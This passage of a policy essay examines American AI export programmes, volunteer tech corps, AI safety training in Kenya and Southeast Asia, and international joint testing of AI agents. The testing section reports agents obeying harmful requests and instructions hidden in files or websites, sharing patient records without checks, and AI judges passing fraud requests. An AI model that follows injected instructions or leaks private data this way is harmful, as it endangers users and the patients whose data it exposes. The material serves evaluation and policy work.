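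Some sales from the menu might have happened without the program. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If a company would have sold a hospital the same system without Washington's help, the program did not cause any safety habits that came with it.

### Volunteers for American AI

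Countries that buy through the program can ask for help from the Peace Corps, the American agency that has sent volunteers abroad since 1961. Its new initiative is now called the Tech Prosperity Corps. On 20 February 2026, the National Peace Corps Association's *Peace Corps Launches Tech Corps Initiative* (2026) quoted the agency's announcement with the earlier name, "Tech Corps". The same announcement now uses the new name (Peace Corps, 2026), although the page's web address still contains the old one.

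Volunteers must be American citizens over 18 with a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, or comparable work experience. They need not have studied computer science. They serve for 12 to 27 months, including three months of training in the host country, according to the Peace Corps' *American Technology to Power Prosperity*. Experienced professionals can also mentor projects online for 5 to 15 hours a week. *US Plans Peace Corps Revamp to Gain Edge in AI Over China* (Lowenkron and Eastland, 2026) reported that the government planned to send up to 5,000 volunteers, with 500 in the first group. Xi later promised 5,000 training places, but the American figure is for people who would teach.

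The Peace Corps says volunteers might, for example, work in a hospital that has bought an AI system that writes clinical notes and suggests diagnoses. They would fit the system into the daily routine, adapt it to the local language, train the staff and develop privacy rules. Elsewhere they might teach farmers to use a crop-monitoring app, or help an education ministry work out where AI tools would be most useful before it decides what to buy.

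A recent graduate advising the ministry could have real influence over procurement. She could ask whether a tutoring system had passed any tests, or say that a school didn't need the system. But the agency's job description focuses on getting people to adopt American AI. Its examples include privacy work and, in agriculture, setting up ways to check training data, but not testing a finished system for harmful advice or advising a customer against using it. The hospital would need such tests most, because a wrong diagnosis can injure a patient even if the system keeps every record private.

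The Peace Corps promises volunteers extensive language and cultural training but does not describe any lessons on AI risk. A separate plan commits the agency to responsible and secure adoption of AI, but it concerns AI within the agency, and it is unclear whether volunteers will learn anything from it. Even a short exercise would help, such as giving trainees a system that fails in the local language and asking whether they would let a clinic use it.

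Volunteers may also have mixed loyalties. Engineers from the companies that supply the applications can mentor them, and the Peace Corps suggests those companies as possible employers afterwards. A volunteer who finds a serious fault may therefore have to report it to someone she hopes will hire her. But her contacts at the company could also help get the fault fixed quickly, and she is freer to complain than the company's own staff because the Peace Corps pays her living costs.

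How volunteers behave may shape what local staff learn, as it did for the Tunisian officers who watched their American hosts. Nurses who see a volunteer check the AI's notes against what the patient said will probably learn more about oversight than they would from a slide.

The Peace Corps does not appear to have sent any Tech Corps volunteers abroad yet. It had hoped to announce openings as early as spring 2026 and have volunteers at work that autumn, but openings depend on the first sales, and the Commerce Department did not name any consortia until mid-November. Even if a country bought a system in December, volunteers could hardly start work before spring 2027, because the agency would first have to recruit them, complete medical and legal checks and train them for three months.

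### The case that good practice travels with exports

In *The Other AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article published two days before Trump signed the order, Lu and Winter-Levy (2025) describe how exports might improve safety abroad. They argue that if other countries run American systems built to American technical standards, Washington will have more say when those countries write rules on data security, privacy and model safety. American companies could also bring stronger data centre security and safeguards against misuse. Switching suppliers would require new infrastructure, new software and retrained workers, so the first supplier's practices could last a long time.

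The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* makes the bolder claim that American standards for using and developing AI will spread with the technology. This would most likely happen through default settings, for example if an American chatbot comes with a filter switched on.

However, the company chose to include the filter, and another American company may not. Exporters also have commercial reasons to keep safety requirements light. Lu and Winter-Levy report that Chinese cloud providers in Southeast Asia typically charge 20 to 40% less than American ones. If an American seller also insists on a month of testing, its customers wait longer for a more expensive product.

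Many people advising Washington want it to talk less about values. In *Comments to ITA on the AI Exports Program*, Omaar (2025) urged the Commerce Department to stress economic and security benefits and not to become a gatekeeper for AI exports. Lu and Winter-Levy similarly recommend fewer lectures and more help with local problems. This is probably good sales advice, because a health minister would rather have help shortening queues than hear about democratic AI. But if nobody argues for a safety norm, it can spread only through the product itself or the conditions of sale.

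### Who has to do what

The administration's AI Action Plan promised to support deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", as quoted in *Promoting the Stack*, a guide to the program by the think tank IAPS. The call for proposals turned that condition into duties for exporters. The table compares those duties with what a buyer would still have to arrange, unless its contract or national law makes the exporter responsible.

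| Subject | What the consortium must do | What remains for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Supply protective measures and name the standards they would meet | Check that the measures work on its own systems |
| Privacy | Describe the measures in the package | Apply its own data law |
| Ownership | Keep out members and partners controlled by "countries of concern" such as China | Decide whether it also wants Chinese systems outside the package |
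| Export controls | Identify items and uses that may be restricted, describe its compliance program and obey the law | Meet any licence conditions |
| Model evaluation | No specific duty | Test for misuse, dangerous abilities and errors in local languages |
| Unsuitable uses | No specific duty beyond export controls | Decide where not to use AI |
| Staff training | Optional | Find teachers or request volunteers |

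The call imposes duties on exporters in four of the seven areas, and all four concern security, privacy or control of the technology. It leaves model evaluation, the practice that Lu and Winter-Levy's argument about misuse depends on most, to the companies and their customers. Many American developers do test their models before release, but a ministry in Nairobi cannot cite the call to request the results, and the tests may not have covered Swahili.

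The two American standards named in the call deal with cybersecurity and come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. One is a general framework for managing risk, and the other sets baselines of security and privacy controls for computer systems. An engineer could follow both and keep intruders out of a model that still helps its authorised users commit fraud. Exporters may also use "comparable frameworks" that suit the target market, so a country with demanding standards of its own could make an American company adopt them.

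The call gives workforce training even less weight, making it one of four optional items in a proposal, alongside items such as letters from interested buyers. Consortia generally do not have to name the local companies that would provide the training. The department could therefore approve a package without knowing who would teach the buyer's engineers or what the engineers would learn.

### Tighter rules for chips

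The US government sets tougher conditions for advanced chips. Its deal with Qatar sets rules for physical and remote access to the chips and includes "know your customer" checks, in which a data centre establishes who is really using its computers. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance.

The Bureau of Industry and Security took the same approach in a wider rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), due for publication on 19 November. The rule restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The aim is to keep those companies from training advanced models on American chips. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia,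 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Engineers at such a data centre will have to learn to check customers whether or not they agree with American policy. In the four levels of evidence, this would be practice without belief, and Washington can enforce it by withholding chips. The norm is also narrow, because the checks cover only who is using the computers and whether a rival state is backing those users. A customer could pass them and then build a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

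IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed adding "sovereign evaluations toolkits" to export packages. These combinations of hardware and software would let a country assess American models for itself. The Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House science office could give priority to packages that include a toolkit, working with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for AI testing and standards. A toolkit would give engineers regular practice in testing, which a two-day course cannot. IFP also hopes it would make buyers trust American models over competing ones, so a ministry should be free to add its own tests rather than rely entirely on the seller's.

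### Standards for agents

American officials announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative when they introduced the volunteer corps in India in February 2026. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), NIST will help develop standards that make agents secure and able to work with one another. These standards matter for exports because packages such as Salesforce's consist largely of agents. An agent that can change a patient's appointment or pay a supplier can cause harm directly, while a chatbot can only suggest harmful actions.

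Developers might build a standard limiting an agent's permissions into their products, and importing countries would then receive the standard with the software. The call for proposals does not currently require consortia to follow any standard for agents. "Secure" could mean only that outsiders cannot hijack the agent, but a hospital also needs to know whether the agent will stop and ask when an instruction is unclear.

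At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told governments to reject attempts at global governance of AI. This is in tension with the executive order's goal of getting them to adopt American governance models. Kratsios could reply that countries remain free to choose American standards, whereas an international body might impose its own. But an importer with little money and few experts may have little choice in practice, particularly once its hospitals depend on one supplier.

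### Companies that make their own agreements

IFP notes that American AI developers were already promoting their products through agreements with governments before the program, and some of these agreements include training.

In February 2025 OpenAI and Estonia announced that the country's secondary schools would get a version of ChatGPT for education. The national scheme was to start with about 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers. In November 2025 Anthropic and Iceland's education ministry announced a pilot that would give hundreds of teachers training materials and access to Anthropic's model, Claude. That month Anthropic, Rwanda's government and the African training company ALX also announced plans to train up to 2,000 teachers and some civil servants.

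These were launch targets, not counts of people who finished a course. Most of the intended trainees were teachers or students, who will use AI but are unlikely to test a model or write procurement rules. The Rwandan civil servants more closely resemble the engineer who drafts a testing rule after a course abroad. Teachers can still pass on a safety norm to many people, for instance by showing a class how to check a chatbot's answer against a textbook.

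Governments could test whether this happens by training teachers in some schools before others. Researchers could give teachers in both groups a lesson plan in which a chatbot had made two factual errors and asked for pupils' medical details. They could then count how many teachers corrected the errors and how many refused the request, which the number of accounts opened would not show.

### Dependence and the freedom to mix suppliers

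European critics worry that Washington could use access to its technology as leverage. GPPi suggests that the American government might offer its most restricted technology only to countries that buy American products across all five layers, or promise concessions on other issues to countries that choose American AI over Chinese or domestic technology. Washington has already shown it can cut off access by imposing export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, though it later lifted them. India is also hedging against heavy reliance on American technology, according to Just Security's *Export Controls*.

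IFP shares some of this concern, writing that most countries want American technology "but not American dependency". Yet it recommends cloud services partly because they tie customers to American infrastructure for the long term and let the provider cut off anyone who misuses them. A buyer has to trust that Washington will use that power only against misuse.

Dependence also makes it harder to insist on safety. If a hospital cannot run its wards without a supplier's AI, its managers will be reluctant to reject a faulty update. Similarly, Turkey may hesitate to shut down reactors that supply a tenth of its electricity.

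Kratsios responds that sovereignty means owning and using the best technology, and that countries should seek strategic autonomy without trying to make everything themselves. The program allows some of this autonomy, since a customer can buy one layer from an American consortium and keep its own applications, and packages can include data centres in the customer's country.

Customers have less freedom to combine American and Chinese technology. Consortia cannot include Chinese companies or Chinese open models, though a ministry could run a Chinese model separately. Lu and Winter-Levy expect large countries such as Brazil and Indonesia to deal with both powers, and advise Washington to accept some Chinese presence. But they would require companies that receive large numbers of American chips to remove Chinese networking equipment, which would rule out some combinations.

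GPPi describes Europe's choice as either supporting its own suppliers, which costs more and for now means less capable models, or buying the market leaders' products and becoming dependent on them. Governments can choose differently for each layer. Finland mixed suppliers this way at the Loviisa nuclear plant, but it had a power company that could redesign the plant.

A ministry that mixes suppliers needs similar skill. Its engineers can run the same misuse tests on two models and reject the worse one, but they also have to learn both systems. A model that passed its tests alone may fail once a local company connects it to patient records, so the ministry would have to test the combined system itself or state in the contract which supplier must do so.

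## AI safety courses and joint model tests across borders

AI safety organisations run courses because they believe advanced AI could do great harm, and they hope their graduates will help prevent it. A vendor's exam, by contrast, has a few questions about risk and many about products. If any training abroad passes on a view of risk, the safety courses should. Most of the organisations that run them do not sell AI, so they are not exporters, but many of their ideas come from the United States and Britain, where the field first grew.

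### Courses in Southeast Asia and Kenya

AI Safety Asia is a non-profit based in Manila, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Asia (AISA)*. It aims to train people in the region, advise on policy, and reduce both catastrophic risks and everyday social harm. One of its projects runs workshops where Southeast Asian leaders plan for imagined crises, including an AI arms race, widespread job losses, and an accident caused by a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend). The leaders then write "Preparedness Playbooks" together, according to Paris Peace Forum's *RAISE SEA* (2025).

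A crisis exercise teaches risk differently from an exam. The organisers choose the crisis, so an official who spends a day deciding how her ministry would respond to a misaligned system can argue about the response but has to treat the danger as plausible, at least for that day.

AI Safety Asia, founded in 2024, also advises governments. Within about a year, it had held six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups that informed the recommendations in *AI Safety Governance, The Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025), a report on the region's 11 countries from the think tank Brookings.

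On Manifund, a website where projects look for donors, it asked for $60,000 to hold a session at an AI summit and follow it up, half of it for staff time. With about $100,000, it would add a reception, hosted with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Canadian research institute Mila, to bring senior Asian officials into a "high-trust setting". These plans show that the organisers value personal contacts, which Haas also considered important for spreading ideas, although a funding request is not evidence that anyone donated.

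Other programmes are closer to ordinary courses. The AI Governance Accelerator in the Philippines lasts ten weeks, with weekly seminars and practice in policy writing. It also helps participants meet others in the field and decide whether a career in it would suit them. In *Launch of AI Policy Fellowship*, CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi announced a 2025 programme on the foundations and governance of AI for policymakers, regulators and other officials. Its graduates might influence national rules sooner than those of the Philippine course, since they already work in government.

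The Initiative for Longtermism in Africa (ILINA) supports African researchers through fellowships. One former fellow, Sienka Dounia, is now a research associate at ILINA and works on technical alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He told Grace Chege, an ILINA colleague writing for Brookings, that developers can be sceptical when he asks for access to their models. His career is only one case, but it suggests that a fellowship may add researchers to the safety field before it influences any government ministry.

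### A community with its own careers and money

The AI safety field grew out of overlapping groups, including effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources; longtermists, who consider protecting people in the far future a moral priority; and people who studied threats to human survival. Together they built web forums, careers advice services, forecasting projects, research groups and prize competitions. A student can discover AI safety on a forum, get advice on entering the field and later work for an organisation whose donors share her concerns.

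The core of this network fits most of Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Its members share the principled belief that people should act now to prevent a catastrophe, and the causal belief that more capable models could escape human control or help someone cause mass harm. Their policy aims include testing models before release. They agree less about what counts as good evidence. Forecasts of AI's progress and experiments on existing models can both be influential in the field, though a forecast may take years to check. The arms control experts Adler studied also disagreed among themselves but still influenced a treaty.

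Most people who take a ten-week course do not belong to this community when they finish. Some want a qualification, and others may leave more sceptical than they arrived. Selection is also likely to be strong, because someone who spends ten weeks of evenings studying AI risk probably worried about it already.

Grants can perpetuate a community's beliefs even if no donor insists on them. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded many of the field's organisations, researchers and media projects. Applicants who knew the fund's priorities had a reason to propose work on them. The community survived the fund's closure after FTX went bankrupt, so it did not depend on a single donor.

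Chege writes that AI funding in Africa goes mainly to development problems such as health care, farming and education. She advises safety researchers to seek some of this funding by explaining how AI risks could damage those projects, for example if a model misled pupils with false information. Researchers who follow this advice may end up studying different risks from those that drew them to the field.

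Course organisers could test whether they teach people to weigh evidence or only to share a worry. They could ask participants, before and after the course, what finding would make them less concerned about loss of control over AI. Graduates who could not name one would look more like a lobby than an epistemic community, as Haas defines the term.

### Governments that test models together

Governments have their own network for AI testing. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya as a founding member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. Kenya News Agency reported that the Kenyan envoy, Philip Thigo, told the meeting the network should be a global platform for technical expertise.

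The group was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership was the same in July 2026, when UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first agreed guidance.

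That guidance covers how to define the aim of a test, choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), make results comparable and keep records. Its most notable source is a publication by the American standards agency NIST, so American testing methods are reaching other governments through joint drafting as well as through exports. UK AISI's summary mentions no rule on when to keep a model off the market. Members can adopt the methods and still disagree about which dangers matter or what to do about a bad result. In Haas's terms, the network's staff are therefore closer to a profession than to an epistemic community. The removal of "safety" from the network's name fits that description.

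### Two AI agents in nine languages

The network's third joint exercise tested AI agents. Members published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led that on cyberattacks. The United States belongs to the network but does not appear among the participants.

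For Singapore's part of the testing, the organisers chose risks that ordinary people already face, such as scam emails and assistants that mishandle private data. They took most of the 156 tasks from public benchmarks. Some of these were written for chatbots and had to be adapted, for example by turning a question about how to do something harmful into an instruction to do it. France contributed one of the benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation. The agents worked with imitation tools, such as a mock search function for the code-sharing site GitHub, so that they could not harm anyone.

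Members then translated the tasks and tools from English into eight languages, including Kiswahili, Hindi and Korean. Most started with machine translation and had native speakers check it. The tools were harder to translate than the tasks because they contained code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would look incompetent, or even safe, only because of that failure.

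Singapore ran the main tests and sent the results to the other members with a scoring guide. Human scorers read each agent's reasoning, the tools it used and its final answer, then marked the task pass or fail. Two more AI models judged the same material. Singapore kept their verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human scorers, a change members had asked for after the previous exercise.

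The table compares results for the larger of the two agents. The overall Kiswahili percentages for the first two situations combine the fraud and leakage scores that Kenya reported separately.

| Situation | Tasks | What a safe agent should do | Passed in English | Passed in Kiswahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | 93 | Refuse | 49% | 33% |
| The user's request is harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden harmful instruction | 38 | Ignore the hidden instruction | 66% | 79% |
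| The request is harmless but vague or unexpectedly risky | 25 | Ask for details or leave out sensitive data | 68% | 72% |

Across all the languages, the larger agent passed an average of about 46% of tasks and the smaller one 23%. Both agents date from 2025 or earlier, and each was tested only once per language, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents. Seah and colleagues say they cared more about improving the methods than about the results.

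### What the scorers disagreed about

The AI judges disagreed with the human scorers on 15 to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The AI judges were usually more lenient. In one task, a user told an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges classed the request as harmless. Some judges also passed agents that had started a harmful task and then stopped to ask for more details. Human scorers counted this behavior as partial compliance.

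People also disagreed about whether an agent should always refuse to unblock a website, and whether it may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In a country that blocks news sites, the government and its citizens would probably disagree about the first question, so a shared test can contain a political judgement that looks technical.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the previous exercise, contains a clearer example. Members tested two models in ten languages, and Canada scored the Cantonese answers with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt meant to get a model to break copyright involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The request was legal there, so a refusal would have been a mistake.

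Some of the Kiswahili results in the third exercise also suggest that members applied the scoring guide differently. Thirteen fraud tasks contained a hidden harmful instruction. In Kiswahili, the larger agent passed all of them and the smaller one failed all of them. The larger agent passed only 31% in English and 23% in Japanese. It probably wasn't that much safer in Kiswahili, since it did worse there when users asked for harmful things directly. Translation may have broken some of the hidden instructions, or Kenyan and Japanese scorers may have had different standards for a pass. The members could probably find out by rescoring each other's answers to these thirteen tasks.

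### What Kenya took from the tests

Kenya's role grew between the two exercises. In the earlier one it evaluated Kiswahili answers to prompts that others had chosen. It reported, for instance, that an AI judge had failed to recognise an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In the third exercise it also wrote tasks. Apparently the same four people worked for Kenya both times, so they could apply what they had learned, though they may have known much of it already.

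The third exercise also gave Kenya evidence of how AI agents behave in Kiswahili. The smaller agent replied in Kiswahili only 74% of the time and often switched to English. The larger one agreed to share patient records for "research purposes" without checking who wanted them or whether the patients had consented. The AI judges disagreed with Kenyan scorers on about 40% of the Kiswahili tasks, so a ministry that relied on such a judge would get many wrong verdicts. The Kenyan team recommended investing in fluent human scorers, adjusting AI judges for Kiswahili and testing agents with well-meaning users as well as malicious ones. A syllabus from London or Washington would probably not have included these practical lessons.

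Kenya's part in the joint tests counts as practice on the four levels of evidence, since Kenyan officials or their partners wrote and scored tests. But Singapore ran the main tests for everyone. France and South Korea also ran their own versions, while Kenya did not. To check a new model itself, a Kenyan regulator would need computers, access to the model and staff who could set up the software. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* says Kenya still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems.

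Computing power is expensive in Kenya. Chege reports that one Nvidia A100, now an old chip, cost 75% of the country's annual GDP per person. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* suggests that members pool money so that those with fewer resources can join working groups. Pooled funding would help most if it let Kenya run tests at home, because a country that only scores answers cannot choose which model to test.

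### Whose risks come first

Many researchers in poorer countries object that the AI safety field focuses on future models while current systems already harm people. At the 2025 Brookings webinar *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, spoke of data centres that use scarce water and power while Pacific countries face rising seas, and asked, "Safety for whom? Safety from what? Safety where?" Chege, speaking about Africa, defined safety as preventing harm from frontier systems, but included present risks that could grow and said that poverty, conflict and weak institutions affect how countries can respond.

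In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments published over ten years on AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Latin American governments alone have 234 documented algorithms. The two researchers argue that the government institutes will not fill this gap because their mandates cover frontier models, not the systems already used to decide who gets welfare or medical care.

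One audit found problems with a model that a Latin American government used to score 3.9 million children for risk, so that social workers would know whom to help. Its developers had trained it to predict which children would enter a programme that separated them from their families. They chose that outcome because it was the easiest to predict, although many children suffer abuse without ever entering such a programme. Even for this outcome, the model missed about a quarter of the separated children at the risk level that triggered an alert. Testing whether the model would help with a fraud would not have revealed these problems. To find them, an auditor had to ask what the model predicted and which children it missed.

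Galdon Clavell and Magaard overstate how narrow the institutes' work is when they say it covers only risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and election interference. The joint exercises tested for fraud, privacy breaches and other everyday harms in languages such as Kiswahili. Their main point still holds, because the agents in those exercises used simulated tools in a laboratory, and a hospital's own system, with real patients and overworked staff, could fail in other ways. The network may be moving toward testing whole systems rather than models alone, since Singapore's institute has published advice on how to do so.

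They also argue that the shortage of audits comes from a lack of money and demand more than a lack of skill. Their organisation, Eticas, worked with Germany's development agency to assess thirteen AI projects in Africa, Asia and the Pacific. The teams cooperated, but a team that followed every recommendation earned no certificate or advantage in winning contracts. Eticas carries out audits, so it would gain from more demand for them. The argument is still a serious problem for anyone who runs courses, because a trained evaluator can do little if nobody will pay for an evaluation or give her access to the system.

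### Severe risks that cross borders

At the same webinar, Jam Kraprayoon of the think tank IAPS explained why poorer countries should care about frontier models too. Even a country that doesn't develop frontier AI can be harmed by it, or have criminals on its territory who use it against others. Criminal networks in Myanmar and Cambodia run scam centres where hundreds of thousands of people work, and the scams cost Americans billions of dollars a year. More capable models could help these networks clone voices, write convincing messages and break into computers.

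Kraprayoon wants the people who design tests to learn from Southeast Asians who know how the region's scam centres operate. In *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) add that the region is developing its own approaches to safety even though others leave it out of important discussions. If they are right, a course on frontier risk in Manila should have a local police investigator among its teachers.

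Fraud is a convenient example for this argument because it is already common and could become much worse. The two sides are harder to reconcile over loss of control, which Pacific governments can do little about, or over a data centre's water use, which no model evaluation measures. A ministry with three AI specialists still has to decide who takes which course.

Several African proposals try to cover both kinds of harm. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories from the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of Britain's 2023 summit: malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society. It illustrates them with African examples, such as altered audio that spread false stories during Kenya's 2022 election and facial recognition that Ugandan police used to track suspects. Peru's engineers similarly adapted foreign knowledge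 when they wrote their own limits on how far a building may sway.

Segun and colleagues call for an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly African Union forum, public education about AI, and policies that protect the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic effects. They also want an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. One co-author, Stephanie Kasaon, contributed to both joint exercises, so she had seen how misleading tests in a single language can be. But there is no evidence that the proposal came from that experience, and other African researchers had already called for similar institutions.

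A shared institute would be cheaper than 54 national ones, and it could keep a team together when one government loses interest. It would also have to choose between testing next year's models for dangerous abilities and auditing a welfare system already in use. Its funders would probably influence that choice, as donors do in the wider field.

### From a course to a national rule

Nobody seems to have traced any part of a country's AI policy to one of these courses or joint tests. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes AI bills from 2023 in Kenya and Nigeria and a strategy that the African Union released in July 2024. The joint tests could not have influenced these documents, which came before the network's first meeting. The fellowships are harder to rule out, since the safety field was already training people by then.

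Other influences are easier to see in the documents. The African Union's strategy shares some wording with the European Union's AI Act, but it groups risks differently, with separate categories for the environment and for African values. The Kenyan bill sets out principles such as human safety and privacy, and it would license people to work with AI and robots. Critics say it lacks effective means of enforcement.

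Kenyan officials now hear about severe AI risks from several sources, so the effect of any one course will be hard to isolate. In September 2026, policymakers and academics met at Daystar University for a presentation of the latest *International AI Safety Report* (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). An official at that meeting could also have taken the Strathmore fellowship and worked with someone who scored the joint tests.

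Kenya's Communications Authority may be the best place to look for an effect. It has set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications. If the authority began to require tests in Kiswahili, with human scorers and a record of every tool an agent used, its rule would closely resemble the joint exercise. The case that the exercise influenced the rule would be stronger if one of the four Kenyan contributors had helped to draft the rule and an earlier draft had contained no such tests.
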